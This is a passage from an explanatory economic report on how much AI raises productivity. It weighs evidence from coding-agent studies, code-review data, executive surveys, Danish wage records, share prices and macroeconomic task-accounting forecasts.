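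The measured gain from AI also depends on what researchers count. Counting *commits*, or saved changes, tends to overstate the gain because an agent may save its work after every small step. A merged pull request is better evidence of useful work because someone usually approved it, but a one-line fix counts as much as a new payment system. A *release*, a packaged version for users, is closer to what a customer gets. But counting releases can understate the gain, because a project that releases every month may keep that schedule even if each version has twice as many new features.

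### A quarter more merged changes at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft's engineers had access to two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had regularly merged code before then.

To estimate what these engineers would have merged without the agents, the researchers sampled colleagues who never used either tool, split them at random into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They fitted a statistical model to the previous 461 days to relate the adopters' output to that of the ten groups, then used the groups' output after 5 January to predict the adopters' output up to 29 April. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. If they worked the same hours as before, their output per hour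 was also 24% higher than it would have been.

As a check, the researchers pretended the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found a difference of −1.1%, which could easily be chance. The method removes the effect of anything shared by adopters and non-adopters, such as holidays, but not of anything specific to adopters, such as if many of them were finishing a product that spring. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be noise.

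Microsoft's staff had been able to use GitHub Copilot in their code editors for several years, including its agent mode. The 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to these existing AI tools, and the gain over working with no AI could be larger. But people who try an agent in its first week are probably keener than average, and their colleagues might gain less. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

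Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50% more when they used one on at least five days. This doesn't mean that more use would cause more output, because an engineer in a week full of meetings has little reason to use an agent and little to merge, however useful the agent is.

### A company that set out to double its output

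In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. (This figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

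AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When the researchers compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months, their main estimate was that AI raised output by about 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by roughly another 31% as use accumulated (1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46). The 31% is less certain, because developers who ship more code for any reason also accumulate more AI-written code. Methods that treat adoption as a single step give estimates from 14% to 42%, and the lowest aren't clearly different from zero. The estimates may also be too low, since about a third of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

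Developers don't appear to have split their work into more pull requests, even though an official target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall. But none of this shows how useful the extra work was, and the pull requests may be larger partly because the code is wordier.

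The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. The company and its tools were the same in both cases, so this is some of the best evidence so far for the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI helps more with new code than with mature code. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not explain the difference.

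He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company was keen on AI, had many new repositories and set no limit on spending. Its average monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the tool cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Who checks the extra code

The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

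| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment. When they did review AI-made pull requests, those took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than the same author's other work of similar size in the same month.

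Code quality did not visibly drop. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. After merging AI-made code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were. But these are short-term measures, so they miss code that works today but will be hard to change in two years. They also depend on someone noticing the defects, and fewer people are reading the code.

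Thin review is common elsewhere too. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. AI may not always be the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in public code from 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-made pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

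Industry data can suggest much larger changes. Michels and colleagues cite records from software teams in which review time rose by 441%. Companies that sell software for tracking developers often publish such figures, and their customers aren't a random sample. A rise in total review time could also just mean there was more code to review. The figure is best treated as a sign of the direction of change.

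The work of maintaining the code is harder to see in company records. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that started accepting pull requests from agents with similar projects that didn't. It separated 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool from 117 that already used AI code editors.

| Change after agents arrived | Agents came first | AI editors came first |
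|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

The standard error of the +3% estimate implies a 95% interval from about −14% to +23%, so a moderate gain from adding agents to older AI tools is still possible, and the estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the Microsoft result. The 19% rise in warnings could also be chance. The rise in complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, is statistically clearer in both groups. But agents can't have caused all of it, because complexity in the projects with AI editors was already elevated two months before the first pull request from an agent. The rise is a reason to worry about future maintenance, but it doesn't show how many hours that maintenance will take.

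### From code to users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI from lines of code to releases, through which changes reach users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many of them probably used AI without leaving a public trace. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

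| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The headline that AI raised coding activity by 180% and releases by 30% comes from the last column. That column also includes agents that work unsupervised, except in the releases row, where the study has no estimate for them. The researchers got these totals by adding up effects from different groups of adopters, some in 2022 and others in 2025, and never observed a single group going from no AI to 180% more commits.

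The percentages are also averages across developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 40. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. The 62% figure is more relevant to an argument about what AI does for busy professionals. Some of these increases may reflect people adopting new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits afterwards, which the researchers treat as an upper limit on this bias.

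AI tends to write wordy code, so the steep drop in gains from lines of code to commits may be weak evidence of bottlenecks. The drop from commits to pull requests is also doubtful. With autocomplete, the gain falls from 36% for commits to 11% for pull requests, but in randomized trials of the same tool at three companies, the estimates were 14% for commits and 26% for pull requests. Those trials had wide margins of error, but they don't support a loss at that step. The small rise in releases is harder to explain away, although release counts miss any improvement in what each version contains. The effect on releases also varied by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex.

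Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the new software, tracking apps on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 on Apple's and Chrome's stores, and less or hardly at all on the other two. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users.

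The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. If a bank writes software to automate its loan paperwork, for example, the download counts don't change.

### Was code ever the constraint?

These results may mean that writing code was never the main limit on software output. The blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that writing and testing code makes up 25 to 35% of software development work. If so, doubling the speed of that part would raise total output by 14 to 21%, and making it instant would raise it by 33 to 54%. The rest of the time goes to working out what to build, reviewing, meeting and debugging.

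Demirer and colleagues formalise this idea. At each stage of production, people combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier output grows by a factor A while human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what comes into it. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code yields 21% more merged changes, ten times as much yields 26%, and an unlimited amount still yields only 26%. Past a certain point, producing more code hardly increases merged changes unless people can review it faster.

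The researchers inferred the elasticity of 0.25 from the shrinking gains, so it isn't independent evidence of a human bottleneck. The same calculation would give a low elasticity if AI merely inflated the counts at the early stages. The formula also holds human effort at each later stage fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing.

The other reading is that organisations haven't yet adapted to how quickly AI can write code. Early adoption was shallow. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined popular projects that had received pull requests from agents between May and July 2025, and the median project had only one or two in those three months. Demirer's own advice, reported by MIT Sloan, is to look for where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help there, which assumes that the later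 bottlenecks can be eased.

Output counts did rise at the company with the doubling target. In one analysis, the gain grew from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine, while automated reviewers took over much of the checking. If coding took up the share of time Bain reports and AI helped with nothing else, even the more cautious estimate of 1.46 times would require coding to be nearly instant. This is evidence against a fixed limit set by the share of time spent coding, but weaker evidence that the company achieved more, because it may have raised the count partly by accepting less scrutiny.

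The gain may have grown over time because the models improved, so its growth doesn't by itself show that organisations are adapting. Demirer and colleagues mainly credit the models, because the effect on early users of Claude Code rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effect of new models from the general increase in AI use. When they ran the same test on a made-up model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

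A more reliable model would need less checking, so a bottleneck in review is partly a limit on capability and doesn't belong only to the diffusion version of the sceptical argument. For consumer software, demand may be the limit that lasts longest, because neither a better model nor a better-organised software company gives people more hours to use apps. Whether business software faces a similar limit is unknown, because neither the Microsoft study nor the study of the doubling target measured what customers got from the extra code.

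## Company surveys, profits and pay

If AI makes a company's teams more productive, the company should eventually sell more per employee, make more profit or pay its staff more. Figures for whole companies also reflect the meetings, approvals and lost deals that trials of single tasks leave out. But sales and profits also depend on prices, rivals and the economy. Researchers therefore either ask managers how much of a change came from AI, or compare people and firms that use AI with similar ones that don't.

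### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys. The American and British teams recruited executives by phone and didn't pay them, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

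About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment. The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a large negative effect to a large positive one. To calculate an average, the researchers counted small effects as 2.5% and large ones (over 5%) as 7.5%. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29% over the three years. About 11% of executives reported any effect, so the average among them was about 2.6%.

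An executive would struggle to notice a 1% gain from AI, since sales per employee often move by more than that for other reasons. Some of those who answered "no impact" may therefore have had small gains. At the other extreme, a company that had doubled its sales per employee thanks to AI would have been recorded as a gain of only 7.5%. The survey is good evidence that large gains were rare at the end of 2025, but it can't reliably distinguish a small gain from none.

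The same executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percent a year. Americans expected 2.3% and Germans 0.9%. The 1.4% average depends on how the researchers scored the answers. About 12% of executives expected a gain of more than 5%, and if they meant 20%, the overall average would be about 2.9%. Even 2.9% is far below what someone expecting transformative AI within three years would predict.

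Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives' forecasts deserve some trust, because their predictions of their own firms' sales and employment have been informative. In one of the national panels, firms that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others later grew about 5 points more. Forecasts about AI have a shorter and worse record. In the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

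### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of AI adoption differ enormously.

| Survey | Date | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | February 2024 | US businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 5% |
| US Census Bureau | December 2025 | US businesses using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 | US firms using any of several AI technologies, weighted by employment | 78% |
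| Yotzov and colleagues | Winter 2025–26 | Firms in four countries generating text with language models | 41% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Part of the difference comes from weighting. A simple share of businesses counts a corner shop as much as a bank, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Weighting the Census figure for February 2024 by employment raises it from 5% to 9%. The definition of AI matters too, because the list that Yotzov and colleagues gave executives also included robotics and older forms of machine learning. In an earlier version of their paper, Yotzov and colleagues also say that the people who fill in the Census form usually aren't executives and may not know what the firm uses, and that some respondents to internet surveys may only claim to be executives.

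The Census Bureau regularly surveys a broad sample of businesses, which helps in tracking change, but its two figures in the table come from different questions. The bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and in late 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. Part of the rise from 5% to 18% therefore comes from the new wording. Businesses' answers in December 2025 implied that use would rise from 18% to 21% over the next six months. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one person drafts emails with a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

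Yotzov and colleagues therefore also asked the executives how much they personally used AI at work.

| Use in a typical week | Share of executives | Hours assumed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% | 0.5 | 0.21 hours |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% | 3 | 0.72 hours |
| More than 5 hours | 7% | 7.5 | 0.53 hours |

Average AI use is about 1.5 hours a week, and the 7% who use AI most account for over a third of the total. In a separate survey of around 3,000 people, American employees averaged 1.8 hours. Use is growing quickly. Among British executives, it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

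### Barely used, or not much help?

A small average gain might mean that AI doesn't help, or that it helps but people hardly use it. Imagine 100 firms of equal size, and suppose they divide in the same way as the executives: 7 use AI heavily, 65 lightly and 28 not at all. Then

average gain = 0.07 × gain from heavy use + 0.65 × gain from light use + 0.28 × 0.

| Hypothetical case | Heavy users gain | Light users gain | Average over 100 firms | Average if all used it heavily |
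|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps, but few use it much | 10% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10% |
| AI helps little | 3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 3% |

The 1.0% figure alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, which have very different implications for what happens as use spreads. With the same split between heavy users and the rest, the 0.29% that executives reported would be consistent with a gain of about 4% for heavy users and none for the rest.

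Light use doesn't fully explain the small gain, however. At 1.8 hours, employees spend 4.5% of a 40-hour week using AI. If they got twice as much done in those hours as they would have without it, total output would rise by 4.5%, about fifteen times what executives report. Either AI helps much less than that while people use it, or most of the benefit never reaches sales. (Coding agents complicate this sum, because they can work for hours after a few minutes of instruction.)

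How much people use AI also depends on how useful it is. People who found that it saved them hours would presumably use it more, unless their employer restricted it or they had never learned how. Other surveys support both readings. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that most of the firms surveyed in the central US used AI only experimentally or to a limited extent, but that those using it reported meaningful efficiency gains, especially on administrative and routine tasks.

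In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, a column based on a survey of 734 senior financial executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found that adoption among US firms was widespread but shallow. The executives reported positive effects on productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. The gains seemed to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs, so looking only for lower costs would miss much of the effect.

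### Profits and what companies say about them

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had made any contribution to their organisation's EBIT (profit before interest and tax). The figure was 39% a year earlier (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), but with roughly 1,500 respondents in 2026, the drop could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the share of AI-using organisations that had moved beyond pilots to wider use rose from 38% to 44%.

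A yes-or-no question about whether AI contributes to profit doesn't measure further gains at firms that had already answered yes. If AI's contribution at a bank rose from 1% to 4% of profit, the bank would answer yes in both years. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its value significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. This makes it less likely that the unchanged share answering yes conceals rapid growth in gains among early adopters.

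At the same time, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. They may be overestimating the improvement, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Even if they are right, their employers may not have found a profitable use for the time saved. The gains may also be going to AI suppliers instead of adding to profits, since about a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited how much AI their organisation used.

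Tinkoff and colleagues draw lessons from the successful 6%. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. But the group contains only 92 people, and the survey can't show that redesigning work caused the profits, because well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in saying that reorganisation increases profits.

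The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used about 490,000 transcripts of quarterly earnings calls from 5,198 US firms between 2000 and 2025. The researchers searched for words such as "efficiency" and had a language model judge whether each passage was about AI. According to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, AI's share of the sentences about productivity rose from 1.5% in late 2022 to 15.6% in late 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences concerned the future, compared with 74% of other productivity sentences.

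If that 95% also held in late 2025, fewer than one in a hundred sentences about productivity described a gain that AI had already delivered. The researchers conclude that measurable effects "remain mostly ahead", as CIO Dive quotes them. That wording is generous, because executives would talk about future gains before a real boom, but also if they wanted to impress investors and had nothing to show yet. Fortune (2026) reports a similar finding from Goldman Sachs, that a record 70% of management teams at the large US companies in the S&P 500 discussed AI on their calls, but hard numbers on the benefits were scarce.

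The widely repeated claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail is much weaker evidence than any of these. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public AI projects. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one to use. The 5% is therefore a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Of those that did, about a quarter succeeded.

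"Success" meant that users or executives had described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a useful tool that nobody had evaluated would count as a failure. The report's success figure for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT was 40% of organisations. Neither number comes from a representative sample.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Danish data allow a stricter test, because researchers can link workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their pay and working hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers.

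Chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if it didn't. But they already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the gap alone doesn't show that chatbots made them more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' pay had changed since then. They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch.

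*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that users saved an average of 3% of their working time and that little of the gain reached their wages. Pay would have risen by about 3% if employers had passed on the whole gain, and by about 1.5% if they had passed on half. The later estimates rule out the larger increase but not the smaller one. A null result on pay is therefore compatible with a real but modest gain in productivity.

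Pay had not detectably changed even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day, a result that is harder for optimists to explain. Saving an hour of an eight-hour day would raise output per hour by about 14%, which is a lot for employers to leave unrewarded in occupations where pay is negotiated individually. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that users may overestimate the savings, or that they value easier work enough to accept unchanged pay.

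About 85% of users said they spent at least some of the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. AI also created some new work. Many teachers reported checking homework for AI-written text, and even among teachers who had never used a chatbot at work, 10% said AI had added to their workload.

The one change in the official records was that chatbot users became more likely than non-users to move to a new occupation. The pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers, although people often change jobs for better pay anyway. Too few users moved to affect average pay.

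The study's pay records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. Its revenue records for firms end in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether workplaces that embraced chatbots became more productive. Their comparison would also miss any change that affected users and non-users equally, though they give several reasons to think such effects were small.

### What profits and share prices imply

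Investors have money at stake in judging AI's effects correctly, but analyses of the market also disagree. In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found no payoff from AI outside the large technology companies. Blumenfeld, Hazell and co-authors estimate that share prices imply a 32.6% rise in productivity in software engineering.

AI can make ordinary companies more productive without raising their profits, because a company's profits rise only if it keeps the savings. If every accounting firm saves 10% of its costs and they compete for clients, fees fall and the clients get the benefit, so accounting becomes more productive while the firms' profits stay the same. The profits of large technology companies are also a poor measure of productivity, because some of those companies sell chips, computing power or AI itself, and their earnings partly reflect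 how much everyone else is spending on these products.

Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can contain information about gains that haven't arrived yet. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt and co-authors that compared companies by how much of their staff's work AI can do. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the companies with more of this work gained about 5% in value relative to the others.

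Estimating productivity gains from share prices requires further assumptions. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million a year and spends $50 million on software engineers, and its share price rises 10% more than that of a similar company with no engineers. Investors apparently expect an extra $10 million of profit a year (ignoring tax). If that comes from doing the same engineering for $40 million, the engineers' productivity must rise by 25% (50 / 40 = 1.25). But if investors think the company will lose half of its savings to competition, the total savings must be $20 million, and the same share price rise implies a 67% increase in productivity (50 / 30 ≈ 1.67).

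The implied figure therefore depends heavily on who is expected to keep the gain, and investors may be wrong about AI. A software company's shares could also fall while its engineers became far more productive, because its customers' engineers had become more productive too. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents.

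Slok's finding and the share-price estimate could both be right, even if the 32.6% gain had already happened. A company with $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs might spend 3% of those costs, or $2.7 million, on software engineers. If the engineers became 32.6% more productive, the company could get the same work for about $2.04 million. Its profit would rise from $10 million to about $10.7 million, which would be hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

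## From time saved on tasks to growth of the whole economy

A country's gain from AI, like a company's, depends on how much of its work AI affects. To predict what AI will add to the whole economy, economists multiply the saving on each kind of work by that work's share of the economy, then add up the results. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and say most forecasters use it. The forecasts they cite for AI's effect on labour productivity still range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year over the next decade.

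### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem. For small changes,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ,

where s is a task's share of the economy and c is the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of doing it.

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 10%. The same bookkeeping gets done, and people and equipment worth 0.2% of the economy are free to do something else. If AI also cuts the cost of writing advertisements, which makes up 1% of the economy, by 20%, the total gain rises to 0.4%. Even free bookkeeping would add only about 2%, because that is all the country spends on it.

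The formula is reliable only for small changes, because a large fall in the cost of a task also changes how much of it people want and its share of the economy.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), who estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% at most over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. His estimate uses four inputs, which Aghion and Bunel (2024) set out in *AI and Growth* before substituting their own.

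1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 19.9% of GDP. This comes from a study by Eloundou and co-authors, who judged which tasks a language model could make significantly quicker.
2. Within ten years, it will be profitable to use AI on 23% of that exposed work. Svanberg and co-authors estimated this share for computer vision by comparing the costs and benefits of adopting it. Multiplying 0.199 by 0.23 gives 4.6% of the economy.
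3. On those tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27%. Acemoglu averaged 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and 14% from the customer support study.
4. Labour accounts for 57% of the cost of exposed work, and equipment, buildings and other capital for the rest. The total cost of a task therefore falls by 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%.

Multiplied together,

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070,

a gain of 0.70% over the decade. That matches the first version of the paper, from April 2024, which gave 0.71% according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The later figure of 0.66% would follow from a labour share of about 0.53 if the other inputs stayed the same.

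The third input mixes two scales, since 14% more output per hour is a 12% cut in time. Correcting that lowers the average only slightly, from 27% to 26%. Even if AI did all the work covered by the 4.6% without any human labour, the formula would give only 0.046 × 0.57, or 2.6% over ten years. So the forecast is low mainly because Acemoglu expects AI to affect less than a twentieth of the economy within a decade, rather than because the trial results are modest.

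### Other economists' inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the 57% labour share but change the rest. For exposure they use 60%, from Pizzinelli and co-authors, who looked at the abilities that work requires instead of judging task by task. That figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar.

They also object that the 23% covers only what is profitable at current costs, so using it assumes that AI won't get any cheaper for ten years. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. Svanberg projects that if this continues, AI would be profitable for about half of the exposed work by the end of the decade, and for about 80% if costs halved every year. These projections are still for computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models.

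For the saving on each task, they use 40%. They include the web-server trial, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow, and they count the customer support gain as 25%, the level it reached after a few months. The result is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068,

or 0.68 percentage points a year for ten years. It is easy to confuse this with Acemoglu's 0.66%, but his figure covers the whole decade, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about ten.

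Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is 3.0 times Acemoglu's, their share of profitable work is 2.2 times his, and their saving per task is 1.5 times his. On a log scale, exposure accounts for about half of the gap between the two forecasts, profitability for a third, and the saving per task, which comes from trials, for only a sixth. When Aghion and Bunel use the lowest and highest values they consider plausible for every input, their forecast ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

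Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) built their estimate industry by industry in *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper for the OECD. They assume a 30% gain on each task. Adoption after ten years is 23% in their lower scenario, similar to the early spread of electricity, and 40% in their higher one, similar to that of computers and the internet. The higher scenario also assumes that AI can help with more tasks once companies have built other software around it.

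They don't multiply the time savings by labour's share, because a programmer who finishes early also frees up her computer and desk. They do count the effect on customers. If lawyers become cheaper, anything that requires contracts becomes cheaper to make. Their main scenarios add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The group's range has since moved up. Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025) quotes 0.3 to 0.7 points from a wider OECD team, and the abstract of a later version of the paper, reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), gives 0.3 to 0.9.

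### An estimate from conversations with Claude

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, November 2025) uses estimates by an AI model, Claude, instead of trial results. Tamkin and McCrory work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the person with AI. It estimated that the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

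The researchers then matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. They weighted each task by the time workers spend on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as zero. If the whole US economy adopted the AI of 2025 for the observed tasks over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year, and total factor productivity by about 1.1.

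The calculation uses logarithms, so large time savings count for more than in the simple version of the formula. A task that takes 80% less time goes five times as fast, so it counts as ln(5) ≈ 1.61 instead of 0.8. The ten-year total of 18%, divided by 1.61, is about 0.11. The tasks that contribute to the result therefore make up only around 11% of US wages, if all of them save about the average amount of time.

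| Estimate | Work AI can help with | Share of that work using AI in ten years | Saving or gain per task | Labour share applied | Extra total factor productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, low adoption | About 36%, implied | 23% | 30% | None | 0.25 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, high adoption | About 50%, implied | 40% | 30% | None | 0.6 |
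| Tamkin and McCrory | About 11%, implied | 100% | 80% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

(The implied figures are worked backwards from the results. The two for Filippucci and colleagues include the effect on customers, so they overstate exposure itself.)

The economists disagree mostly about how much of the economy AI will reach, and the savings per task they use all lie between 27 and 40%. Anthropic's forecast depends far more on its 80% saving. With Acemoglu's 27%, it would fall from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 0.35. If people overrate the time AI saves, that is therefore a strong objection to Anthropic's forecast but a much weaker one to Aghion and Bunel's.

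There are good reasons to doubt the 80% figure. Claude estimated it from conversations, which leave out any time people spent fixing the result afterwards. In one example, curriculum development that would have taken 4.5 hours took 11 minutes, but a teacher may well have rewritten the curriculum later. People also bring Claude the work it suits best, while the calculation applies the saving to every instance of the task in the economy. Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a fair result given that Claude had only a title and description for each task, but it measures how well Claude judges the length of a task, not how much time AI saves.

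Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate in January to allow for tasks that fail. It multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate, which Claude again judged from transcripts. The forecast for labour productivity fell from 1.8 points to 1.2, or to 1.0 with data from businesses that build Claude into their own software. The adjustment is probably too small, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when the person has lost the time spent writing the request and finding that the answer was wrong.

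A footnote in the same report shows that the forecast is also sensitive, more worryingly, to how often a task must appear before the researchers count it. Using a larger sample of a million conversations, they chose a minimum of 200 because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. A minimum of 15 would have nearly tripled the forecast, to roughly 5 points a year. Fifteen conversations in a million are weak evidence that AI speeds up a task across the whole country, but a minimum of 200 is arbitrary too.

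### What the formula leaves out

Some of the time spent checking the AI's work is already counted in the estimates. A trial that times a whole task includes the minutes spent reading the AI's work, so Acemoglu's 27% should reflect them, at least for the tasks in those trials. Anthropic's figures include only what happens during the conversation. Leaving out later checks and the time a colleague spends on review makes the forecast too high.

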